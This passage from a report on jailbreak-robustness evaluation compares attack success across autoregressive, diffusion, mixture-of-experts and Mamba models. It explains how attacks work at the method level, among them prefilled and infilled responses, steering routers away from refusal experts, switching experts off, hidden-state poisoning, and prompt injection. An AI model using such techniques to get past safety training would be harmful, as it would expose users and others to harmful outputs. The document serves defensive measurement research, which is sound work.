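For attacks without access to the weights, the simplest common unit is the finished response, which can be counted on any architecture regardless of how the model produced it. *DARWIN* (2026) introduces an automated jailbreak method and compares it with six others, limiting each method to 60 queries to the target. It also reports the average number of queries each method used.

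Attacks that use the weights may test thousands of candidate prompts without asking for a full response, so processor time on the same hardware measures their effort better than the number of responses. It should include time spent on any helper models and preparation, divided by the number of requests.

Preparation is easy to overlook when comparing attack budgets. *RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on mixture-of-experts models and compares it with GCG. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps and the new attack for 300, both with 128 candidates per step, which gives totals of 64,000 and 38,400 candidates. GCG had the larger search budget, so budget can't explain why it did worse. But the new attack also required analysing the model's internals on hundreds of example texts and running a preliminary search for good settings, and the step count includes neither.

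Evaluators can collect the same number of responses from each model to learn which resists better per attempt, or spend the same time or money on each to learn which is more exposed in practice. If a diffusion model responds in one second and an autoregressive model in five, an hour allows five times as many attempts on the diffusion model. Evaluators should choose one method before the test and report enough data for readers to work out the other result.

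Nasr and colleagues object to budget limits in general, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much effort it takes to break. Their objection is right for estimating the worst case, but comparing two models requires a limit. One solution is to compare the models with equal budgets, then give the best attack on each model far more resources and report that result separately, without ranking the models on it.

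### When the attacker can write part of the response

Fairness is hardest to achieve at the editing level. On an autoregressive model, the attacker can fix only the opening. If $x$ is the request and the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$, the model $M$ draws its own first token from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\,\cdot \mid x,\, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k),$$

and everything after that is up to the model. On a masked diffusion model, the attacker can fix tokens $\hat y_F$ at any set of positions $F$. The model fills each remaining position $i$ according to

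$$y_i \sim P_M(\,\cdot \mid x,\, \hat y_F,\, \text{the tokens filled in so far}), \qquad i \notin F.$$

When $F$ contains only the first $k$ positions, the attacker has fixed an opening on both models. This is the closest match available. The evaluator can give both models the same openings and the same number of attempts.

The length of the opening matters because "fixing the opening" can mean supplying very different amounts of text. *J-Anchor* (2026) separates short openings from deep ones, which contain several sentences or part of an answer. DIJA can supply even more. On average, 62% of the tokens in its prompts were blanks for the model to fill (range 15% to 79%), and the attacker wrote the rest, including the request itself. If DIJA beats a one-line opening, the reason could be the amount of supplied text, its position or both.

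The position of the blank tokens affects how often the attack succeeds. With 50 blank tokens in total, DIJA succeeded on 31.5% of HarmBench requests against LLaDA-Instruct when the blanks formed a single stretch and on 55.5% when they formed three. Plain requests succeeded 17.7% of the time.

The models also differ in how easily they can refuse once the attacker has fixed part of the response. After a fixed opening, an autoregressive model can write a refusal and stop. A diffusion model with fixed words near the end of its response can refuse only in the blanks, and the attacker's words still follow. The attacker's greater control may therefore account for part of the diffusion model's higher ASR, even if both models have the same tendency to refuse.

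Forcing the diffusion model to write from left to right, as He and colleagues did for GCG, would remove the feature under test. It is better to keep each model's normal behaviour and limit the conclusions:

| Comparison | Fair? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only attacks with equal budgets | Yes | Which model is more exposed to customers who can only send text |
| The same fixed opening on both models | Yes, with equal length and attempts | Which model recovers better from a bad start, but not the diffusion model's worst case |
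| The best attack that each product allows | Yes, between products | Which product is riskier to offer, but not which architecture is safer |
| Fixed words throughout one response against a fixed opening on the other | No | Nothing about architecture, because the attacker's control differs too |

Published figures mostly allow only the last, unfair comparison. DIJA's ASR ranged from 47% to 90% across four diffusion models and two benchmarks. On most of the large autoregressive models that Struppek and colleagues highlight, the best kind of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests, with five attempts each. With all 115 attempts, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all of these models. We can't tell from these figures which architecture is weaker, because the requests, judges, number of attempts and model sizes all differ. But they are evidence that the weakness Wen and colleagues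 present as unique to diffusion models has a close counterpart in autoregressive ones.

Scoring needs the same care because the attacker has written part of the text. Struppek and colleagues showed their judges the request and the model's own words but not the fixed opening. The words a diffusion model puts in the blanks may make no sense alone, so the judge needs to see the whole text with the attacker's words marked.

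### Mixture-of-experts models

A suite built only for autoregressive transformers and diffusion models would soon be out of date, and it would already miss an important weakness of many current models. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores all the experts for each token. With $\mathcal{T}(x)$ as the set of experts with the highest scores for input $x$, the layer computes

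$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} w_i(x)\, e_i(x),$$

where $e_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $w_i(x)$ its weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer and uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for any one token. It writes from left to right like any other chat model, so an evaluator could easily assume that the usual attacks fit it.

The attack from Xu, Belguith and colleagues uses text chosen to steer the router away from the small group of experts that refusals depend on. An attacker needs the weights of the target or a closely related model to prepare the attack, but only text input to carry it out. The researchers tested it on 313 harmful requests.

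| Model | Plain request | GCG | Routing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 2.6% | 8.0% | 72.2% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.2% | 6.2% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 19.8% | 78.6% | 89.1% |
| Average of all seven models | 7.1% | 21.9% | 69.3% |

An evaluator who ran only plain requests and GCG on the Qwen model would have found no successes. Xu, Belguith and colleagues argue that GCG does badly because the discrete choice of experts disrupts the gradient. That explanation can't hold for every mixture-of-experts model, because GCG reached a 78.6% success rate on DeepSeek's. Part of their own attack discourages refusals directly, which might help on any architecture, though they report that removing any part lowered the attack's success. All seven targets were mixture-of-experts models, so the results don't show how much of the gain is specific to this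 design.

Attackers can also exploit the weakness in models whose weights they don't have. In *Misrouter*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) prepared prompts on open models and sent them to six commercial services built on related models. Existing text-only attacks had an average ASR of 20.8%, while one of these attacks combined with their routing method reached 39.7%. Some of the difference may come from their choice of attack, since 20.8% is an average over several. GCG prompts often had almost no success when transferred. A suite should therefore record the access needed to prepare an attack separately from the access needed to carry it out.

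An attacker who controls how the model runs can switch experts off. In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) raised the average ASR on eight open models from 7.3% to 70.4% this way, usually by disabling fewer than 20% of the experts in each layer. But more control doesn't guarantee a higher ASR. When Xu, Belguith and colleagues tested two other attacks that intervene directly in the experts, they averaged only 33.3% and 17.0%, partly because the models often produced gibberish.

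### State-space models

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, January 2026) examined a weakness that ordinary jailbreak benchmarks don't test for. It showed that a short piece of text can make a Mamba model lose much of the information from earlier text. The attack can work with text input alone, and relies on a state-space model being unable to access earlier tokens directly. In the formula $h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$, each new token multiplies the old state by $A_i$. If every factor is at most $\rho$, with $\rho < 1$, at most a fraction $\rho^L$ of the old state remains after $L$ tokens. With $\rho = 0.5$ and six tokens, that is less than 2%.

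To measure the forgetting, the researchers gave models the abstract of a scientific paper, then the disruptive text, then six other abstracts, and finally two true-or-false questions about the first. They converted accuracy into a score,

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right),$$

so guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 1.

The paper's main comparison is unusually well matched. Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b have the same number of parameters and the same training data, and neither has been fine-tuned. Mamba's score fell from 0.242 to an average of 0.091 over seven disruptive texts, a drop of 62%. The paper reports a 41% rise for Pythia, though its results table implies a rise closer to 59%.

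Either way, Pythia scored only 0.033 without an attack, which means it answered 51.7% of the questions correctly. It had almost nothing to forget, so the comparison is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that answered every question correctly without an attack and hardly got worse with one. This is better evidence, but SmolLM3 has had instruction training, and the questions may be too easy to reveal partial forgetting. The researchers knew of no Mamba model of similar size with such training.

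They also tested Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters. Seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers, and the rest can look back at earlier tokens. The seven texts had almost no effect on Jamba. An optimised text reduced its score to zero but did the same to Pythia, so this isn't evidence of a weakness specific to state-space models.

The researchers then tried prompt injection, where hidden instructions compete with the user's task. Adding disruptive text to the injection raised its success rate on Jamba from 49.0% to 74.3%. On Llama models, the rate rose from 40.3% to 51.0% at 8 billion parameters and fell from 27.2% to 16.5% at 70 billion. The added text combined several standard tricks that can also work on transformers, so forgetting may explain only part of the rise on Jamba.

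None of these experiments measured whether a model gave harmful answers. Forgetting could help an attacker if the model lost a safety instruction from its system prompt, but it could also make a jailbreak fail if the model lost the request. A suite should test for both effects on state-space models and refit the attack to each model in that family. The seven texts had mixed effects on the newer Mamba-2, but a targeted search found others that reduced its score to zero.

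### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests an autoregressive model and a diffusion model with equal budgets on the same 100 requests, so each number of successes is also the ASR in percent. All figures are invented.

| Access level | Attack | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Plain request | 3 | 0 |
| Text only | Stored prompts | 14 | 0 |
| Text only | Adaptive search | 30 | 18 |
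| Text only | Made for the architecture | 16 | 27 |
| Part of the response | Fixed opening | 62 | 35 |
| Part of the response | Made for the architecture | 66 | 81 |
| Weights | GCG | 58 | 9 |
| Weights | Made for the architecture | 74 | 70 |

The any-attack rate again counts a request as broken if at least one attack breaks it. If the two successful text-only attacks on the diffusion model both break the same 11 requests, the rate is $18 + 27 - 11 = 34$, or 34%.

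The calculation requires a record of which requests each attack succeeded on, because the totals don't show the overlap. In this example, an attacker with more access can also use the attacks that need less access, so each row of the next table includes the successes from the previous rows.

| Access level | Shared attacks: autoregressive | Shared attacks: diffusion | All attacks: autoregressive | All attacks: diffusion |
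|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 35% | 18% | 38% | 34% |
| Part of the response | 70% | 42% | 76% | 88% |
| Weights | 82% | 45% | 91% | 95% |

With the shared attacks alone, the diffusion model looks safer at every level of attacker access, by 17, 28 and 37 points. When each model also faces the attacks made for it, the diffusion model's lead shrinks to 4 points against text-only attackers. It scores 12 points worse when the attacker can edit the response and 4 points worse when the attacker has the weights.

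With 100 requests, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. To judge the gap of 12, the evaluator should look at the requests on which the models differ. Suppose 19 requests jailbroke only the diffusion model and 7 jailbroke only the autoregressive one. If the models were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. So the diffusion model is probably more vulnerable in a product that allows editing, at least to these attacks. For a text-only product, the test gives no good reason to prefer either model.

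Adding attacks can only raise the any-attack rate, so both models should face the same number of attacks. The attacks should also be different enough to break different requests. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), combining several fixed openings did about as well as the best single one on two of three models, perhaps because the openings were too similar. But on a Qwen model, the best opening succeeded on 98% of requests and the next best on slightly over 60%, so a suite with only one opening could easily understate the risk.

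The stored prompts broke none of the 100 requests on the diffusion model, but their true success rate needn't be zero. If it is $p$, then $n$ independent requests all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 100$ the bound is 2.95%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 requests with no successes. The real bound is higher if some requests are near-duplicates or if the judge misses harmful responses. If the judge catches 90% of them, the bound rises to about 3.3%.

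The bound applies only to the attack that failed. In the example, adaptive search breaks 18 of the same requests. Xu, Belguith and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a Qwen model. GCG broke none of 313 requests, which puts its upper bound just under 1%, while the routing attack succeeded on 70.6%.

### Reporting the results

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They recommend stating exactly what the test measures and giving the judge's error rates by model and by attack. A report on the diffusion model in the example, offered through an API that allows editing, could look like this:

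| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Model and version, diffusion mode, 512 tokens, 32 denoising steps, sampling settings, system prompt, test date |
| Access | Customers can send text and edit the response. They don't have the weights |
| Requests | The same 100 for both models, with sources, topics and the number of near-duplicates |
| Attacks | For each one: the access needed to prepare it and to carry it out, the assumption it relies on, and the models its authors developed it on |
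| Budget | 60 finished responses per request and attack, plus processor time for preparation and helper models |
| Judge | Definition of success, version, and rates of false alarms and misses for this model under each attack |
| Plain requests | 0 of 100, with 60 attempts each |
| Any-attack rate, text only | 34% (95% interval: 25% to 44%) |
| Any-attack rate, with editing | 88% (80% to 94%) |
| Attacks with no success | Stored prompts: 0 of 100, upper bound 3% for this attack only |
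| Controls | Which ones passed, which failed and which the evaluator didn't run |
| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, other generation settings |

The evaluator should also publish each attack's success rate and keep a log of every attempt, including its settings, response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a flawed comparison is often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed logs.

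Repeating a run shows how much its results vary by chance. Wen and colleagues ran DIJA three times on each of four models, with different random choices in writing the prompts, and each model's ASR varied by at most 1.3 points. This kind of randomness is therefore unlikely to explain differences of 20 points between studies.

The report should not include the attack prompts. Readers can interpret the results without them, but someone who wants to misuse the model could copy them. If the weights are public, the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Developers could also train on published prompts and improve their score without fixing the weakness.

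Le Mercier and colleagues released their benchmark and code, arguing that secrecy leaves developers and users unaware of dangers that determined attackers could find anyway. This is a good reason to publish that a weakness exists, what access it requires and how often attacks on it succeed, but a weaker reason to publish prompts that produce harmful instructions. Their own prompts did not produce such instructions.

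Keeping the prompts private makes the results harder to check. The evaluator can help by sharing the prompts with the developer and a few independent evaluators under an agreement. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone who later gets the file can then confirm that it contains the prompts used in the original test.

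## Keeping the suite from going stale

Keeping the same prompts makes a suite's results easy to check, but models, attacks and risks change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. A three-month evaluation of Fable 5.1 that began on September 1 would have come out after Fable 5.2 was announced.

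### How a benchmark ages

| What happens | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Developers train on the benchmark's prompts or close copies | The ASR falls on the old prompts but not on fresh ones of equal difficulty |
| Developers patch well-known attacks | Old attacks fail on nearly every new model, while other attacks with the same access still work |
| Scores reach the floor | Most models score close to zero, and their confidence intervals overlap |
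| The requests no longer match current risks | Scores look normal, but recent incidents and new product features fall outside the benchmark's categories |
| The target models become obsolete | The scores describe models that few people use, some of which companies have withdrawn |

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) illustrates patching well. The study ran text-only attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

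| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H4RM3L (fixed disguises for the request) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive prompt, no feedback) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting, only part of the list) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP (a search through many rewritings) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The two adaptive attacks, PAIR and TAP, produced 76% of the confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 92% on Fable 5. The fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts per model.

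Like the disguises, PAP gets no feedback, but it came close to TAP on Fable 5.1, so lack of feedback can't be the only reason the disguises fail. PAP may do better because a language model writes each prompt afresh, which leaves developers no fixed list to train against. An evaluator should therefore be quicker to drop old templates than to drop every attack that doesn't adapt.

Floor effects have already led OpenAI to drop two older prompt-injection tests, which recent models had saturated (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). But a low average ASR doesn't prove that a benchmark has stopped working. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as separated if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. HarmBench's requests had an average ASR of only 18.4% on ten models, yet they separated 34 of the 45 pairs. Models are just as hard to tell apart when nearly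 every attack works as when nearly every attack fails. A new set of prompts chosen for its high ASR averaged 81.8% and separated 32 pairs.

Changes in risk are harder to see in the scores. AdvBench and HarmBench measure text responses, but many current models also run code and operate computers. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the attacker has to get the model to complete a harmful task in an isolated environment, and software checks whether the model completed it. A model could refuse every AdvBench request and still fail a test like that.

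Researchers still often use old target models. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used AdvBench with Llama 2 and Vicuna in October 2026. Such models are useful as positive controls, and anyone can rerun them because their weights are public, but their scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### Has the model learned to resist misuse or learned the test?

A model may have a low ASR on an old benchmark because it refuses harmful requests in general, or because it recognises those particular prompts. Fresh requests of equal difficulty can separate the two explanations:

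1. Write new requests on the same topics, as specific and as clearly harmful as the old ones, and keep them private.
2. Run both sets on reference models that developers finished training before the benchmark came out. These models can't have learned the old prompts, so any difference in ASR shows how far the two sets differ in difficulty.
3. Run both sets on the new model with the same attacks, judge and budget.
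4. Subtract the difference found on the reference models.

For a new model $M$ and a reference model $R$, this gives

$$\text{familiarity gap} = \big[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fresh}}(M) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}(M)\big] - \big[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fresh}}(R) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}(R)\big].$$

Suppose the new model scores 4% on the old requests and 19% on the fresh ones, while the reference model scores 40% and 42%. The new model's score rises by 15 points and the reference model's by 2. The 13-point difference suggests that the new model has partly been fitted to the old requests. With 200 requests in each set, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 2 to 24 points, so a smaller difference would be hard to detect. Using several reference models narrows the interval.

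Rewording the old requests takes less work than writing new ones, and it tests whether the model has learned their exact wording, but it won't detect a model that has learned the underlying requests. Rewording can also be an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a text-only attack that rewords the request and retries, with a reported ASR of 88% on GPT-4o. The reworded versions should therefore be plain and should be run on the reference models too.

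When the suite is used on a new architecture, at least one reference model should share that architecture if possible, because two prompt sets that are equally hard for transformers may not be equally hard for a diffusion model. A converted model such as DiffusionGemma may also have inherited some exposure to old prompts from the model it was converted from.

OpenAI did something similar with attacks instead of requests. For GPT-6 Astra, it built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models try to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If Astra had learned to resist only the attackers it trained against, it should have done much worse on that half. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on the set and an improvement against multi-turn attackers quite different from those used in training. This is decent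 evidence that Astra's robustness extends to attacks it wasn't trained on.

The comparison with older models is weaker. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI built those tests in the same way, with prompts meant to break earlier GPT models, some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI says earlier models should be expected to score lower on its fixed set.

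### How companies test robustness now

Prepared prompts are still in use at all three companies in the table, alongside tests in which someone or something adapts to the model.

| Model | Prepared prompts | Adaptive or outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Jailbreak prompts written to break earlier GPT models | Multi-turn attackers, scored at a range of budgets |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | An automated attacker with 400 calls to the model, plus outside testers |
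| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | An internal set of single-turn jailbreak templates | Red-teaming by outside evaluators |

The last row comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Google's model card for DiffusionGemma, by contrast, doesn't name any attacks. OpenAI's method has also changed. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted the academic StrongREJECT test by inserting known jailbreaks into fixed requests.

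These tests change often enough to make comparisons over time difficult. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attacker test, added seven and upgraded a grader. It then ran the revised test on three older models, so the figures within the Fable 5.1 system card are comparable. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones.

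Franco's study shows what can happen without such a rerun. On PAP and TAP combined, the ASR was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, so the newer model looks three times as vulnerable. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacking model, and a stronger attacker could account for some of the rise. Franco hasn't run the new attacker on Fable 5, which would show how much of the rise is due to the attacker. In Anthropic's own figures, the share of harmful requests that got an undesirable response without a system prompt also rose, from 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1.

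Fable 5 also gave a non-empty response to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Counting only those responses, the ASR under TAP was 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than before. Under PAP it was 0.7% and 9.5%, so the newer model does seem weaker against persuasion. Changes in ASR over time are therefore easier to interpret when the share of empty responses is plotted alongside them.

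### Measuring the effort of an attack

When benchmark scores are all near zero, evaluators can still compare models by how long experts take to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measures how long a team takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that keeps working across the many exchanges a harmful project needs. That time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, but the team had still broken every model it had tested.

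The time needed to break a model also depended on the type of misuse. One model took about five hours to break for a narrow class of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single average over all topics would hide this difference. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in particular safeguards and relatively little to models becoming more capable.

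Davies calls the measure rough. It depends on the team's skill, and attackers improve, so seven hours of work now may represent more resistance than seven hours did two years ago. The measure is also less reliable for a new architecture. Experts who have spent years on autoregressive chat models may be slow to break their first diffusion model because they don't know how it works, which would make the model look more robust than it is. They could practise first on an open diffusion model such as LLaDA, and the report should state how much experience they had.

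FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort as the estimated amount an attacker would spend to find a prompt method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

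An automated search is easier to repeat than a day of expert testing, but it covers only the techniques in the toolkit. FAR.AI says that its figures assume a low-effort attacker and that on some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The dollar cost of an attack also falls when a company cuts its prices, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, even if the model is no easier to break. Reporting the number of queries and tokens as well avoids this problem.

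### Ways to renew a suite

The main ways of renewing a suite differ in how much harder they make it to compare results over time. All of them can carry over the suite's bias towards autoregressive models.

| Method | Cost in comparability | When it repeats the bias |
|---|---|---|
| An open repository of attacks | Low for individual attacks, but combined rates rise with each addition unless someone reruns the old models | When contributors mostly attack the same popular models |
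| Rebuilding attacks from papers | As above, and the rebuilt attack may differ from the original | When the papers tested only autoregressive models |
| Generating replacement prompts | High, because every prompt can change at once | When the models used to generate and select prompts share an architecture |
| Hiding the prompts | Low until the prompts leak | When their builders developed them on one architecture, since secrecy changes nothing about that |

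JailbreakBench is an open repository, but all its stored prompts come from attacks on autoregressive models. Adding more prompts of this kind would do little to help someone test a diffusion model.

Rebuilding attacks from papers has become fast. Jailbreak Foundry, a system presented at ICML 2026, uses one AI agent to plan the code, another to write it and a third to check it against the plan. It then runs the attack under the original paper's settings. Fang and colleagues used it to rebuild 30 attacks, including eight with no official code, in an average of 28 minutes each.

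On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published figures, but individual errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the typical error was 5.7 points. The process also favours high scores, because an attack gets a second round of repairs only if it scores more than 10 points below the published figure. An evaluator who replaces an original attack with a rebuilt one should therefore run both on the same model before continuing a trend line.

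The system has so far updated the attacks more than the assumptions behind them. Fang and colleagues used only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and when a paper had several settings, they chose the most recent GPT model. Their common test uses AdvBench and ten models, none of which is a diffusion model. They leave attacks that need gradients to future work. Someone could give the system papers on diffusion attacks, but would probably have to add support for attacks that write into the model's response.

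Jailbreak Distillation generates replacements instead. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues ran existing attacks on four small open models, starting from HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and collected the resulting prompts. They kept the 500 that worked on the most models, and this set had an average ASR of 81.8%. The fairest baseline, a random selection from the same pool, scored 53.1%, so selecting prompts this way added nearly 29 points.

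Only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order when tested on a newly generated set that shared no prompts with the first. The rankings therefore held up fairly well, but similar rankings don't make the attack success rates (ASRs) from the two sets interchangeable.

They also tested for bias by removing one model family at a time from the four development models. Without the Llama models, the ASR on a larger Llama model fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. Without Gemma, the ASRs on two other Gemma models fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points. This is good evidence against a strong bias towards particular families. But all four development models (two from Llama, one each from Gemma and OLMo) are autoregressive transformers, so the test doesn't measure bias towards an architecture.

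Adding one diffusion model to the four wouldn't fix this. A prompt that works on all four transformers would get four votes and a prompt that works only on the diffusion model would get one, so the selection would discard the prompts needed to evaluate diffusion models. A quota for each architecture would keep them. The evaluator could then repeat the bias test by leaving out a whole architecture.

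Hidden prompts protect best against training on the test, but they become less secret with use, because a company whose model is tested through its own API may be able to read them afterwards. The current jailbreak test from MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers limited secrecy. For text models, MLCommons takes its 1,200 plain requests from a public demonstration set of AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, and applies widely known attacks. It did withhold the names of the models in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

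The main result is the Resilience Gap, the difference between a model's safety score on plain requests and its score under attack. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored lower under attack. For a diffusion model, however, a small gap could also mean that the well-known attacks weren't suited to its architecture.

### A maintenance routine

An evaluator can combine these methods by keeping one part of the suite fixed and renewing the rest:

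1. **Fixed core.** Choose perhaps 200 requests, one version of the judge and a few attacks, including at least one made for each architecture. Keep the core private, and use only this part for trend lines.
2. **Rotating part.** Every three months or so, add fresh requests and recent attacks. Develop the attacks on at least one model of each architecture.
3. **Reference models.** Store the weights of an open model for each architecture and run every edition of the suite on it. If its score changes although its weights and settings haven't, the suite has changed.
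4. **Overlap.** If part of the core has to change, for example because a company withdraws the judge, run the old and new versions side by side on the reference models and start a new trend line.
5. **Dated results.** Give each score a test date and an edition number. Record the exact model version, the attacking model and the share of empty responses.
6. **Familiarity check.** Compare the core requests with the fresh ones in every edition. If a familiarity gap appears on several new models, replace the core.

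The rotating part also needs a rule, set in advance, for removing items. A reasonable rule is to retire an attack when it has failed on every current model in two successive editions, still works on a reference model it used to work on, and has failed again after being refitted to each architecture. Testing on the reference model rules out a broken attack, and refitting rules out benchmark mismatch. Requests need a different rule, since a request that every model refuses may still describe a serious risk. A request should be removed when the risk is out of date or when reviewers can't agree on what would count as a harmful answer.

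Evaluators should apply the rule to all current models together. In Fang and colleagues' tests, attacks that use feedback from the target averaged 71.5% success on GPT-4, while attacks that sample independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, at 26.8% and 50.9%. An evaluator who pruned the suite based on only one of these models could have discarded the attacks that worked best on the other.

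Removing failed attacks also raises the average ASR. If five attacks score 0% and five score 20%, the average is 10%, and removing the first five doubles it without any change in the model. The trend line should therefore use only the fixed core.

Retired attacks are worth archiving. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which catches old weaknesses that return. The archive is also worth running once on every new architecture, because a small developer's first diffusion or state-space model may never have had the safety training that made those attacks obsolete on other models.
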